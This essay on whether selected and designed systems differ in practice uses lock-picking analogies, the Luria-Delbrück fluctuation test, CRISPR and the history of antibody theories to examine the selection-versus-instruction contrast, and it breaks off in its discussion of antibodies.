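# Do Evolved and Designed Systems Differ in Practice, or Only in What They Are?

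## The argument and its terms

A thing can come to fit its surroundings by selection or by instruction. In selection, many variants exist first, and the surroundings determine which ones persist. Instruction starts with information about the surroundings, which shapes the thing to fit them. Biologists have used these terms since about the 1950s to sort theories of evolution, immunity and learning. In everyday talk about organisms and machines, people use the related terms "evolved" and "designed".

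A system that arose by selection and one that somebody designed differ in what they are or where they came from, but whether either difference matters in practice is an open question. One could argue that if the two systems do their work equally well, nothing else separates them. Whether this argument holds depends mostly on what "equally well" means.

### Keys and locks

A key that fits a lock can be found by selection or made by instruction. Selection is trying the keys on a ring one after another until one turns. The keys were already cut, none of them for this lock, and the person trying them learns from the lock only whether each key turns. Instruction is what a locksmith does when he measures how high each pin in the lock has to rise and cuts a blank to those heights, so that the shape of the lock determines the shape of the key.

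Suppose the lock has five pins and each cut on a key can have one of six depths. Then 6⁵ = 7,776 keys are possible. Someone with a complete ring needs about 3,900 tries on average, while the locksmith needs five measurements. The ring works even for a person who cannot see into the lock and has no idea how locks work, but it fails if the right key is missing.

A little more feedback would greatly reduce the number of tries needed to open the lock. If the lock clicked whenever one pin sat at the right height, someone with a box of blanks could keep that cut on the next key and vary another, and would need at most thirty tries. This is cumulative selection, and biological evolution resembles it far more than it resembles guessing all the cuts at random at once.

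The key from the ring and the key from the locksmith both open the door, and they may have the same five cuts, in which case nobody could tell them apart by examining them. Much of the argument's appeal comes from cases like this.

A selectionist system gets its form by first producing variants and then keeping those that do well. An instructionist system gets its form from outside information, which may come from a designer, a template or the environment.

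### Origin and way of working

"Evolved" and "designed" describe where a system came from, and neither settles how it works now. A system is evolved if selection over generations produced it, and designed if an agent chose its form to meet a goal. Some systems are only evolved, some are only designed, some are both, and some are neither.

| | Works by selection | Works by instruction |
|---|---|---|
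| Evolved | The immune system, which makes a large stock of different antibodies and multiplies those that bind an invader | The copying of DNA, in which an old strand serves as the template for a new one |
| Designed | A genetic algorithm, a program that varies candidate solutions, scores them and breeds from the best | A key-copying machine, which traces an existing key and cuts the same outline into a blank |

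The genetic algorithm is the plainest counterexample to people's tendency to equate "evolved" with "selectionist" and "designed" with "instructionist". A programmer had a goal and wrote every line, yet the program finds its answers by variation and test. Its products count as evolved because selection over generations produced them, but a person chose the measure of success.

The labels also depend on how closely one looks. DNA copying is instruction at the level of the strand, since the sequence of the old strand fixes the sequence of the new one. At the level of the single nucleotide, it looks more like selection, because loose nucleotides drift in and the copying enzyme keeps those that pair properly and rejects most of the rest.

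### Where the contrast comes from

The contrast grew out of the dispute over how species change. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that organisms change by interacting with their environment and pass the changes on to their offspring. In *Four Ways from Universal to Particular*, the philosopher David Ellerman (2014) describes this kind of view as one in which the environment gives the organism detailed instructions about an adaptation. On Charles Darwin's view, variations arise first, and the environment filters them without giving instructions.

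Gary Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, which follows the contrast through many fields of knowledge, finds two gaps in Lamarck's account. Lamarck did not explain how a change could reach the next generation, or why the change should be useful, such as why exercise should strengthen a muscle. An organism that responds usefully to exercise or to cold already has a capacity for useful responses, and that capacity also needs an explanation. Darwin's account did not need such a capacity, though he called natural selection the main but not the exclusive means of modification. August Weismann asserted late in the nineteenth century that it was the only one.

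The immunologist Niels Jerne extended the contrast to other parts of biology. In *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955), he proposed that the blood already contains antibodies with some affinity for an invader before the invader arrives. His 1967 essay, "Antibodies and Learning: Selection versus Instruction", generalized the point. In a passage that Cziko quotes, Jerne observed that wherever biologists met something that resembled learning, they first proposed an instructive theory and later replaced it with a selective one. He cited the origin of species, the resistance of bacteria to antibacterial agents, the "adaptive" enzymes that bacteria make in response to their surroundings, and antibodies. He then asked whether the same might be true of the nervous system, so that "perhaps learning is not learning either". *The Nature of Consciousness* links the question to Socrates,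 who believed that learners are only reminded of what they already know. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman later built a theory of the brain based on selection. In *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, a post to a mailing list, Fehlinger (2001) contrasted that theory with plans for an artificial intelligence made of source code.

Four cases give little basis for predicting a fifth, and one of the four fits poorly. Bacteria that begin to make an enzyme when the right food appears are switching on a gene they already carry. No variants compete and none dies out. Jerne could count this as selection only by using the word for nearly anything that is not instruction. The neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, whom Cziko also quotes, had a more modest explanation of the historical pattern, which is that scientists tend to think of an instructive theory first because it has one step and a selective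 theory has two. This explains the order in which the theories appeared but doesn't show which of them is true in a new case.

Cziko goes further than Jerne and applies selection to science and invention, the usual examples of design. The philosopher Paul Thagard had objected that scientists, unlike genes, produce innovations to solve problems they have recognised. Cziko replies that having a purpose does not let anyone see the solution in advance. A researcher who wants a superconductor that works at room temperature still has to try materials without knowing which will succeed. Cziko calls variation "blind" only in this sense, and does not mean that all variants are equally probable or that they are unconstrained. His best example is Thomas Edison, who spent two years trying dozens of substances for the filament of the light bulb, including red hair from a man's beard, before carbonised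 sewing thread worked in December 1879.

Edison's lamp was clearly a designed object, yet it was developed largely through selection. But Cziko's reply applies only to the part of an invention for which no earlier knowledge existed. An engineer who sizes a beam from a table of known strengths is much more like the locksmith than like the woman with the ring.

### A third kind of mechanism

Ellerman objects that selection and instruction are not the only possibilities. He argues that Jerne and others broadened "selectionist" to cover everything that was not instruction, which obscured a distinct kind of mechanism. *Generative Mechanisms* (Ellerman, 2021) illustrates the difference with the eight three-digit binary strings from 000 to 111, where the outcome is to be 010. A selectionist mechanism starts with all eight strings and applies some test of fitness, and the other seven dwindle until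 only 010 remains. A generative mechanism starts with three switches in neutral. The first piece of information sets the first switch to 0, the next sets the second to 1, and the last sets the third to 0, so the other seven strings never exist.

His test for selection is therefore whether the alternatives already exist to be selected from. The immune system passes, because a human makes at least 10¹⁵ different antibody molecules before any invader arrives, according to a textbook estimate he cites. Embryonic development would pass if the body started with a few cells of every type scattered everywhere, and muscle cells multiplied wherever the surroundings suited muscle. It fails because biologists instead find stem cells, whose surroundings determine which type they become.

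Ellerman's favourite example is Noam Chomsky's later theory of how children acquire grammar, in which a child's experience sets a limited number of switches. Twenty switches allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 grammars, and a selectionist learner would have to represent and score very many of them. Linguists dispute Chomsky's theory, but the logical point does not depend on it.

*A Fundamental Duality in the Mathematical and Natural Sciences* (Ellerman, 2024) treats selectionist and generative mechanisms as two sides of a duality that runs from logic to biology. A selectionist mechanism starts with all the elements of a set of possibilities, U, and removes elements until a subset remains. A generative mechanism starts with the coarsest partition of U. A partition divides U into non-overlapping blocks, and the coarsest has a single block containing everything. The mechanism then adds distinctions until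 they single out one element. Ellerman also identifies two other routes, creating elements from nothing and merging distinct elements, as a zoologist does when sorting animals into species. The duality shows that selectionist and generative mechanisms differ in kind, but experiments are needed to determine which one a given brain or embryo uses.

The locksmith's case suggests that setting switches is not quite the same as instruction with a short message, even though the information comes from outside. Suppose somebody sets a key's five sliders from a note with five digits on it. The note only picks out one of the shapes the sliders already allow, whereas a template has to supply the shape itself. Ellerman recounts a similar distinction by the biologist Peter Medawar, who compared a jukebox, which already holds its records and needs only the push of a button, with a record player, which needs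 a record from outside. Medawar meant the jukebox to stand for selection, and Ellerman accepts it because the records are all there beforehand. Yet nothing in a jukebox tests one tune against another, so it illustrates only half of the definition of a selectionist system. Medawar also counted the embryo as a case of selection. Ellerman's test sorts such cases better than Medawar's usage does, and under it, showing that a system is not instructionist is not enough to show that it is selectionist.

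### The pragmatic maxim

The argument that these differences are idle rests on the pragmatic maxim, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1878) set out in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*. The maxim describes the third of three grades of clearness in grasping a concept. Familiarity gives the first and a definition gives the second, as *Semiosis and the Proof of Pragmaticism* (2023) explains. For the third, Peirce told his readers to consider what effects with conceivable practical bearings they take the object to have, and added that "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object". By this rule, calling a thing hard means that many other substances will not scratch it.

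The word "conceivable" covers more than the effects somebody has observed, and Peirce was unsure how much more. In 1878 he imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. He thought then that calling this diamond soft would be unusual but not false. He later withdrew this view and held that it is a real fact about the diamond that it would have resisted scratching. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he reworked his pragmatism repeatedly, particularly in reaction to the work of his friend William James.

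William James (1907) used the maxim to settle disputes. *What Pragmatism Means* describes a camping party that quarrelled over whether a man walking round a tree goes round a squirrel on its trunk, if the squirrel also moves so that the trunk is always between them. James answered that it depends on what "going round" means in practice. The man does go round the squirrel if it means being north, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing from its front to its side and its back. James held that a dispute is idle when nobody can trace a practical difference between the two views.

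### The argument in steps

Applied to selection and instruction, the maxim suggests the following argument.

1. One system got its form by selection and another by instruction, and the two perform equally.
2. What anyone should expect of a system, or do about it, depends only on how it performs.
3. So the fact that one arose by selection and the other by instruction gives nobody a reason to expect or do anything different.
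4. The difference between them is therefore only ontological, a difference in what they are or how they came about, and not pragmatic, a difference that changes what someone should expect or do.

The same steps work for an evolved system and a designed one, and they are valid as long as "perform" keeps one meaning throughout. The conclusion is fairly modest. It allows that the difference is real, and it concerns only what the system itself will do. It does not cover other expectations based on a system's origin, such as geologists expecting fossils because life evolved.

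The argument is related to functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state's kind depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. But functionalists care about the roles that states play inside a system, so they might still see relevant differences between two systems that perform the same outwardly.

### Three senses of "same performance"

As with James's squirrel, much of the argument depends on a phrase with more than one sense, here "perform the same." Two systems may perform the same only in the sense that they score equally on existing tests. Such pairs are common, and step 2 is false for them because people rely on systems in conditions that nobody tested. A device with ten on-off inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible conditions. If two such devices, each with a single on-off output, agree on 1,000 of them, either device could still have any of 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million)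 patterns of output for the other 24. Knowing how each device got its form is then useful evidence. Selection keeps what did well in the conditions where it took place, while a designer provides for the conditions she thought of. This difference is pragmatic because a careful user would look for weak spots in different places in an evolved device and a designed one.

A stricter sense requires equal results under all conditions, tested or not. This removes the problem of the untested cases and makes step 2 much more plausible, but it still ignores how much work it takes to get the results. Selecting among all the alternatives requires producing 2ⁿ variants, while a generative mechanism needs only n settings. For three switches, that is eight variants against three settings, and for twenty it is over a million against twenty. Chomsky made this kind of complaint about the earlier theory of grammar,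 in which the child scores whole grammars against one another. In the interview that Ellerman quotes, he called the approach "theoretically implementable, but completely unfeasible". A proof that both routes end in the same grammar would not have answered him. Cumulative selection narrows the gap, as it did when it cut the tries for the clicking lock from thousands to thirty, but a generative mechanism would need only five settings.

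The strictest sense adds equal use of resources, equal speed and equal ease of change. Step 2 now leaves out very little that anyone could act on, though some philosophers would still object that history helps to fix what a mental state is about. The thought experiment of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a man that arises by chance, raises this issue. The difficulty is now in step 1. Selection uses resources on variants that fail, and Cziko, who defends it, calls the process exceedingly wasteful but considers the waste unavoidable. Instruction needs resources to get the information and the means of using it. Two systems could use the same amount, but there is no general reason why they should.

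Counting more facts as performance necessarily creates a trade-off between the two steps. Step 1 requires the two systems to agree on all of these facts, so each addition can only reduce the number of pairs that qualify. Step 2 requires everything that matters in practice to depend on these facts, so each addition makes that step easier to accept. If performance included every fact about the two systems on which anyone could ever act, the argument would be indisputable but nearly empty, because it would amount to the claim that systems with no differences that matter in practice have no practical difference.

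The keys suggest that pairs meeting the strictest standard are likely to be found among finished products. Two finished keys with the same cuts in the same metal are equally quick to use and equally easy to file down, and how each was made has no further effect on what it does. The two ways of getting a key still differ in practice. If somebody changes the pins overnight, the locksmith takes five new measurements, while the woman with the ring starts again. The argument is therefore much weaker for systems that continue to make and remake their own form, as the immune system does, than for finished products, because differences in how systems work tend to show whenever their surroundings change.

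## Bacteria that resist a virus: equal averages, different spread

Jerne listed cases in which a selective theory had replaced an instructive one, including the resistance of bacteria to agents that normally kill them. For resistance to one virus, biologists decided between the two theories by counting the survivors in different cultures. Both theories could account for the same average number of survivors, but they predicted very different amounts of variation between cultures.

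When a virus attacks bacteria growing in broth, the cloudy liquid clears within a few hours as the cells burst. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant cells have survived and multiplied. Their descendants often stay resistant for many generations, even without the virus. Félix d'Herelle, one of the discoverers of bacterial viruses, believed that the virus itself made these cells resistant. Others, including Macfarlane Burnet, believed that a few cells had become resistant by mutation before the virus arrived, and that the virus killed the rest.

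Neither side could check directly, because the only general way to test a bacterium for resistance was to expose it to the virus. Testing the survivors again did not help, since both theories predict that a survivor's offspring will be resistant, so no one could tell from a resistant colony, any more than from a finished key, how it had come about. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found a way to decide the question by comparing many cultures. Salvador Luria did the experiments and Max Delbrück worked out the theory.

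Luria first tried to measure how the share of resistant cells changed as a culture grew, but his results varied greatly from day to day. In an introduction to a reprint of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins quotes Luria's account of how he solved the problem. At a faculty dance in February 1943, he watched a colleague lose dimes to a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. Luria realised that mutations might produce resistant cells in the same uneven way, and that he could then use the variation itself to answer the question.

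### Two predictions

Suppose each of the N bacteria in a culture has the same small probability p of becoming resistant on contact with the virus, independently of its relatives. The number of survivors then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) both equal r = Np, and a fraction e⁻ʳ of the cultures has no survivors.

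If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of resistant bacteria depends on when each mutation happened. A bacterium that mutates early has many descendants by the time the virus arrives, all of them resistant, while one that mutates just before then has one or two.

Luria and Delbrück measured time in units that give growth a simple formula, N = N₀eᵗ, where N₀ is the number of cells at the start and N is the number when the virus arrives. One unit is about 1.44 doubling times. If each cell has a chance a of mutating per unit of time, the average number of mutations in a culture is

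m = a(N − N₀),

which is almost exactly aN when the culture starts small. The mutations are themselves rare, independent events, so a share e⁻ᵐ of the cultures has none.

The number of resistant cells behaves differently. At a time s before the virus arrives, the culture has Ne⁻ˢ cells, so mutations occur at the rate aNe⁻ˢ. Each of these mutations leaves a clone, a family descended from one cell, that has grown to eˢ members. Multiplying the two gives aN for every value of s, which means that early mutations, though rare, contribute as much to the average as late ones. Over the whole period of growth,

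mean = aNt.

Clone size has a greater effect on the variance, because multiplying a random number by some factor multiplies its variance by the square of that factor. The contribution from time s is therefore aNe⁻ˢ × e²ˢ = aNeˢ, and the total is

variance = aN(eᵗ − 1).

The derivation assumes that the culture grows exponentially, that resistant cells grow as fast as non-resistant ones, and that the chance of mutation per division stays constant. It also assumes that the culture starts with no resistant cells, and that these cells remain rare and do not lose their resistance. Luria and Delbrück checked several of these assumptions. The resistant strains had the same division time and reached the same density as the original strain, and a sensitive test found no sign of bacteria losing their resistance.

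If a culture grows from 200 cells to 100 million, its population multiplies by 500,000, which takes about 19 doublings and gives t = ln 500,000 ≈ 13.1. With an average of one mutation per culture (aN = 1), the mean is about 13 resistant cells per culture. Contact with the virus would produce the same mean if each cell had a chance of about 1.3 in 10 million of becoming resistant.

| | Resistance through contact | Resistance through earlier mutation |
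|---|---|---|
| Mean number of resistant cells | about 13 | about 13 |
| Variance | about 13 | about 500,000 |
| Cultures with no resistant cells | about 2 in a million | about 37% |

Most of this variance comes from extremely rare cultures. A mutation during the first doubling happens in about 2 cultures in a million and leaves at least 250,000 resistant cells, whereas about half of all mutations happen during the last doubling and leave only one or two. An experiment with 100 cultures will probably include none of the largest clones, so Luria and Delbrück also derived formulas for the likely results from a limited number of cultures, leaving out mutations too early to be expected in that number. For 100 cultures in this example, the formulas give a mean of about 4.6 and a variance of about 100, still more than 20 times the mean.

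The two averages can agree at only one culture size. If contact with the virus produces resistance, the resistant share stays constant as the culture grows, but if mutation produces it, the share rises in proportion to time, because new mutants add to existing clones that are growing as fast as the rest of the culture. Luria could not measure this rise. According to Robbins, researchers later confirmed it with the chemostat, a device invented in 1949 that keeps bacteria growing steadily.

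### The counts

Luria and Delbrück used a strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a virus now known as T1. They started each culture with between 50 and 500 cells and let it grow until it was full. They then spread a large amount of virus over a plate of nutrient jelly, added bacteria from the culture, and counted the colonies that appeared over the next two days.

As a control, Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single culture and plated each one. Under either theory, these plates should differ only by sampling chance, so the variance should be close to the mean. The table compares three such controls with four of the experiments on separate cultures. For the separate cultures, they subtracted the variance expected from sampling.

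| Plated | Mean resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 10 samples from one culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| 10 samples from one culture | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Samples from 8 separate cultures | 23.8 | 84 |
| Samples from 10 separate cultures | 62 | 3,498 |
| Samples from 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 87 separate cultures, each plated whole | 28.6 | 6,431 |

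In the experiment with 20 cultures, eleven samples had no resistant bacteria. The other nine had 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 6, 35, 64 and 107. In the largest of the four experiments, 29 of the 87 cultures had none and 17 had exactly one, but four had more than 200. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 28.6, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have no resistant bacteria.

The mutation theory fits these results much better. It predicted the number of cultures with few resistant cells quite well, but in nearly every experiment the spread was even wider than predicted. The two ways of estimating the mutation rate also disagreed. In the series of 87 cultures, the rate was about 0.5 mutations per 100 million bacteria per unit of time when estimated from the cultures with no resistant cells, and about 2.4 when estimated from the average number of resistant cells. Luria and Delbrück attributed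 both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations, which could arise if bacteria mutate more often while they are growing fast.

A mixture of the two routes would also produce a large variance. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, cite a 2017 paper by Holmes and colleagues whose title states that the experiment "does not rule out Lamarckian evolution". But the empty cultures limit how much instruction could have occurred, at least if each cell responds independently. A culture is empty only if no cell mutated beforehand and none became resistant on contact. Since a third of the cultures were empty, the average numbers of mutations and of cells made resistant by contact must add up to ln 3, or about 1.1, per culture. Contact could therefore account for at most roughly 4% of the 28.6 resistant cells in an average culture.

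The test also cannot rule out that the virus plays a role after the mutation. A mutation might only let a cell survive infection, and the infection might then complete the change, which would produce the same clones and the same spread. Luria and Delbrück thought this less likely because Burnet had picked out some resistant colonies by their appearance before any contact with the virus, and the surfaces of these bacteria had already changed.

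In 1949 Newcombe confirmed the main result more directly by spreading bacteria around on a dish before the virus could act. Spreading the cells breaks up any resistant families, so it increases the number of surviving colonies only if such families already exist. The number rose as much as fiftyfold. *What is mutation?*, a 2019 review, reports that the Lederbergs found the same pattern for resistance to many antibiotics.

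### Directed mutation

Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved their conclusion only for the case they studied. T1 destroys sensitive cells so quickly that they have little time to respond, and a slower threat might give a different result. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported experiments in which bacteria that could not use the sugar lactose were given no other food. The bacteria starved but stayed alive, and mutants that could use lactose appeared among them more often than expected. Cairns and colleagues suggested that lactose might cause the mutations needed to use it. This would be instruction, and the idea became known as directed mutation.

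Later experiments did not support it. According to Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, these experiments, including some by Cairns himself with Patricia Foster, showed that starvation induces mutations without aiming them at particular genes. The useful mutations did arise during starvation, however, rather than beforehand. *Experimental Design to Evaluate Directed Adaptive Mutation in Mammalian Cells* distinguishes three possibilities: mutations may occur regardless of the pressure on the cells, the pressure may raise the mutation rate in general, or it may cause the particular mutations that relieve it. The lactose results fit a general rise in the mutation rate.

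Biologists have also proposed ways in which useful mutations could appear more often than others without guidance. *Generation of mutation hotspots in ageing bacterial colonies* describes one, called retromutagenesis. When a cell reads a gene, it opens up the DNA, which makes a change in the strand it reads more likely. The cell then makes protein from the altered strand before the change is permanent. If the new protein lets the cell feed and divide, copying the DNA makes the change permanent in both strands. If the change does not help, the cell keeps starving and does not copy its DNA. Slechta and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2002, in which selection favours starving cells with extra copies of a faulty gene that still works slightly, and these provide more places for a repairing mutation to occur.

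All these explanations are selectionist. Starvation affects how many variants appear and which ones survive, but provides no information about which change is needed. Biologists still disagree over whether the higher mutation rate is itself an adaptation. Koonin and Wolf think it is, because cells elaborately regulate the error-prone repair of DNA and because more than 80% of several hundred natural strains of *E. coli* mutated more in ageing colonies. *What is mutation?* reports that many others argued the mutations could be an unavoidable by-product of repairing DNA.

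### CRISPR

A better candidate for instruction is CRISPR, a defence system found in many bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. A CRISPR array is a stretch of the cell's DNA in which short repeats alternate with inserts. When a virus infects the cell, proteins encoded next to the array can add a small piece of the viral DNA as a new insert. The cell copies the insert into RNA, which guides other proteins to any matching DNA, which they cut up. Daughter cells inherit the insert and therefore the resistance.

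Koonin and Wolf restated Lamarck's theory in modern terms as three conditions: the environment causes a heritable change, the change affects a specific gene or genes, and it adapts the organism to whatever caused it. They argued that CRISPR meets all three and called it a "bona fide" Lamarckian mechanism. The number of possible sequences supports them on one point. An insert is typically about 30 DNA letters long, so there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences. Bacteria take the sequence from the virus, which serves as a template, rather than trying out sequences until one matches.

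*Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity* (Koonin and Wolf, 2016) qualified the claim after new experiments showed that CRISPR systems differ in how they choose DNA to insert. In *Streptococcus thermophilus*, researchers disabled the protein that cuts matching DNA, so that cells could survive inserting pieces of their own DNA. The overwhelming majority of the new inserts came from the bacteria themselves. In normal cells such inserts are fatal, because the defence then attacks the cell's own DNA. This system therefore seems to take up DNA at random, so that most cells die and the few that happen to take up viral DNA survive. Koonin and Wolf concluded that the process was closer to Darwin's scheme.

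One of the systems in *E. coli* is much more selective, and inserts foreign DNA 100 to 1,000 times as often as the cell's own. It takes most of its inserts from places where DNA copying has stalled and broken off. Small, rapidly copied pieces of foreign DNA have many more such places, so the system doesn't need to recognise DNA as foreign. If an existing insert partly matches an invader's DNA, the system is also more likely to take further inserts from that invader. Koonin and Wolf still regard this system as Lamarckian.

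*Darwin's goldmine is still open*, a 2012 critique subtitled "variation and selection run the world", calls the Lamarckian reading misleading. Other critics point out that the process looks Lamarckian only at the level of whole organisms, or that Lamarck's theory gave evolution a purpose. Koonin and Wolf reply that these mechanisms evolved under ordinary selection, in cells already complex enough to have them, and involve no purpose.

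Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate how the system originated from how it works. CRISPR evolved by selection, but it can still work by instruction, and its operation combines instruction with selection. In both species, a template supplies the sequence of each insert. Selection among cells then does most of the sorting of useful inserts from harmful ones in *Streptococcus*, but much less of it in *E. coli*.

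Luria and Delbrück were lucky in their choice of bacterium. Greenspan and Kukan note that the strain had no working CRISPR system, though about half of all bacteria have one. With a working system, some survivors would probably have owed their resistance to CRISPR inserts, and the results would have been harder to interpret.

### How soon each route protects a population

Mutants that arose earlier are already resistant when the virus arrives. Of the cultures of 100 million cells, 37% have no resistant cells and never recover. A culture with one resistant cell needs almost 27 doublings to return to its former size. At 19 minutes per doubling, the rate that Luria and Delbrück measured in broth, this takes about 8.4 hours. A rare culture with 500,000 resistant cells needs only about 2.4 hours.

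If contact with the virus instantly made an average of 13 cells per culture resistant, almost every culture would recover, about 95% of them in 7 to 7.5 hours. Recovery would thus be more reliable than if resistance came from earlier mutations, though those mutations would let a few populations recover much sooner.

At the first attack, CRISPR is slower than this idealised form of instruction, because an infected cell has to insert viral DNA into its genome and make the guide RNA before the virus destroys it. At a second attack by the same virus, the descendants of the survivors already carry the insert. But this protection may not last. Koonin and Wolf observe that even closely related bacteria carry different inserts, which suggests that bacteria soon lose an insert once they stop encountering the virus. By contrast, the resistance that Luria and Delbrück studied hardly ever reverted.

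### What this means for treatment

Suppose doctors treat 100 patients, each with an infection of 100 million bacteria that has grown like the cultures in the example. The drug kills every sensitive cell, and the immune system does not help. On either theory, patients average 13 resistant bacteria each. The drug cures about 37 patients if resistance comes from earlier mutations, but almost certainly none if the drug itself induces resistance on contact.

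Treating earlier helps under both theories, but not equally. If treatment starts at one million bacteria, about 1 infection in 100 would contain resistant cells under the mutation theory, compared with about 12 in 100 under the instruction theory, in which contact with the drug produces resistance. Testing a patient's bacteria beforehand is more useful under the mutation theory, because a high count of resistant cells means that the patient has a large resistant clone. Under the instruction theory, all patients have the same expected count, so doctors would learn little about any one patient from the test.

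*Variation in Mutant Prevention Concentrations* found that the antibiotic concentration needed to prevent resistant mutants varied widely, even between repeated experiments with the same strain and drug. Early mutations are one of several possible reasons. Antibiotics can also affect the supply of resistant cells. According to Koonin and Wolf, many antibiotics trigger a stress response in bacteria that moves pieces of DNA carrying resistance genes between cells.

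Doctors can also treat bacterial infections with viruses, and how a bacterium became resistant affects which virus to try next. *The effect of bacterial mutation rate on the evolution of CRISPR-Cas* describes a test that exposes surviving colonies to two versions of the same virus, one carrying a gene that blocks CRISPR. Bacteria that have lost the surface structure the virus attaches to resist both versions. Bacteria protected only by a CRISPR insert resist the ordinary virus equally well, but the version with the blocking gene can kill them.

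## Antibodies: moulded, selected or designed

Mammals defend themselves against viruses and bacteria with antibodies, proteins that each bind one foreign substance and very little else. Immunologists call a substance that provokes antibodies an antigen. From 1900 until the 1960s they disagreed about how an antibody comes to fit its antigen, and both sides could explain many of the same results. Researchers can now also design antibodies on a computer, so antibodies that do the same work can come from selection inside an animal or from design.

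The history does not quite fit Jerne's pattern of instruction first and selection later, because Paul Ehrlich's theory of 1900 was already based on selection. Ehrlich thought that cells carry side chains of many shapes on their surface, and that a cell overproduces whichever kind an antigen binds. Karl Landsteiner doubted this, because tiny changes to a synthetic chemical altered the antibodies an animal made against it. As the immunologist Gustav Nossal recalls in *Ideas in immunology*, it seemed unbelievable that animals could have ready-made side chains for so many possible chemicals.

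### The antigen as a mould

The template theory holds that the antigen itself shapes the antibody, so the animal does not need a ready stock of differently shaped antibodies. Fritz Breinl and Felix Haurowitz proposed it in 1930, ten years before Linus Pauling's better-known version, according to *Immunology's Coming of Age*. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and in this theory the chain of a new antibody folds against the antigen and keeps that shape.

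Pauling (1940), in *A Theory of the Structure and Process of Formation of Antibodies*, worked out how this might happen. He assumed that every antibody has the same chain as ordinary globulin, a common blood protein, and differs only in how the chain folds. He admitted that no direct evidence supported this assumption. He made it because he could think of a simple way for an antigen to affect the folding, but no reasonable way for it to determine the order of the amino acids. His mechanism has four main steps.

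1. The cell assembles the chain. The middle has one very stable fold, while each end, perhaps 200 amino acids long, could fold in many ways with nearly the same energy.
2. The two ends come free first, next to an antigen molecule. The antigen attracts some parts of each end and repels others, so each end settles into a shape that fits the patch of antigen it touches.
3. One end breaks away, and the middle then folds so that the two ends point in opposite directions.
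4. The finished antibody floats off, and the antigen can serve as a mould for another.

Pauling's theory accounted well for the clumps that form when antibodies and antigens mix. Each antibody can hold two antigens, so if each antigen has room for N antibodies, a complete network contains N/2 antibodies per antigen. From the sizes of the molecules, Pauling estimated a maximum of about three antibodies per antigen for egg albumin, a protein in egg white, and Michael Heidelberger had measured 2.5 to 3. This match was not evidence for the mould, because the calculation uses only the size of the molecules and the number of their binding ends. Any theory in which antibodies have two binding ends makes the same prediction.

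Another of Pauling's predictions did depend on the mould. In his theory, each end of an antibody takes its shape from whatever patch of the antigen it happens to touch. Suppose a chemist attaches two kinds of chemical group, A and B, to the same antigen. If A and B are equally common and equally good moulds, about half of the antibodies that bind these groups should have one end for A and one for B, a quarter should have two ends for A, and a quarter should have two for B. Removing everything that binds A would then remove about two-thirds of the antibodies that bind B.

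Landsteiner and James van der Scheer had tried this with an antigen carrying two such groups. After they removed the antibodies against one group, the serum reacted as strongly with the other as before, so they concluded that it contained few or no mixed antibodies. Pauling thought that their data might not justify this conclusion, and cited measurements by Haurowitz that seemed to show mixed antibodies. His formula predicted about 24 milligrams of precipitate from them, and Haurowitz had found 17. We now know that the two binding ends of an ordinary antibody are identical, so Landsteiner and van der Scheer had good evidence against the template theory before anyone had a strong alternative.

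Pauling also tried to mould antibodies without an animal. In *The manufacture of antibodies in vitro*, he and Campbell described treating cattle globulin and a dye with alkali, which loosens the protein's fold, and then slowly neutralising the alkali. They reported that the resulting solution behaved like a serum with antibodies against the dye.

### Selecting molecules, then cells

In Jerne's 1955 theory, the antigen only selects antibodies already in the blood and carries them to cells that can make more of the same kind, after which it has no further role. Jerne answered the doubt that blood could hold enough kinds of antibody by calculating that, even with 10¹¹ kinds, a millilitre of serum could contain a million molecules of each.

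The weak point was the copying, because cells build proteins from genes and biologists knew of no way for a cell to copy a finished protein. David Talmage and Macfarlane Burnet independently solved this problem by proposing that the antigen selects cells instead of molecules. Burnet remembered Jerne's idea as the precursor of his own. In a recollection in *clonal selection theory*, published by WEHI, the Melbourne institute where he worked, he explains that Jerne's idea would make sense if each cell produced one pattern of globulin "for genetic reasons" and multiplied on meeting a matching antigen.

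According to Burnet's 1957 theory of clonal selection, chance changes in the genes of developing lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, give each cell one kind of antibody, which it displays on its surface. An antigen binds the few cells whose antibodies happen to fit it, and these cells divide and release large amounts of their antibody. Each new cell inherits the gene for the antibody, so no cell has to copy a protein.

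### What each theory could explain

| Observation | Template theory | Clonal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Animals make antibodies against newly invented chemicals | The chemical moulds the chain | Some of the many existing shapes happen to fit |
| One antigen provokes many different antibodies | Chains fold against different patches | Several kinds of cell fit the antigen |
| A second injection gets a stronger response | No ready explanation | The first injection left more matching cells |
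| Animals do not normally attack their own tissue | Needs an added rule | Matching cells die or fall silent early in life |
| A single cell makes one kind of antibody | No reason to expect it | Expected |

The template theory had serious difficulty explaining immune memory, the stronger response to a second dose of antigen. In *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation*, Jerne attributed this response to the larger number of matching antibodies already in the blood when the second dose arrives. The template theory also required antigen to be present in every cell making antibody, however long after the injection. *Living in a Hostile World* adds that the theory could not account for the antibodies babies have at birth.

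Immune memory counted against Pauling's mould, but an instructive theory could still explain it if the instructions could be copied. Before he turned to selection, Burnet had suggested with Frank Fenner that an antigen modifies enzymes inside a cell, and that the modified enzymes then multiply. Cells could then go on making antibody after the antigen had disappeared.

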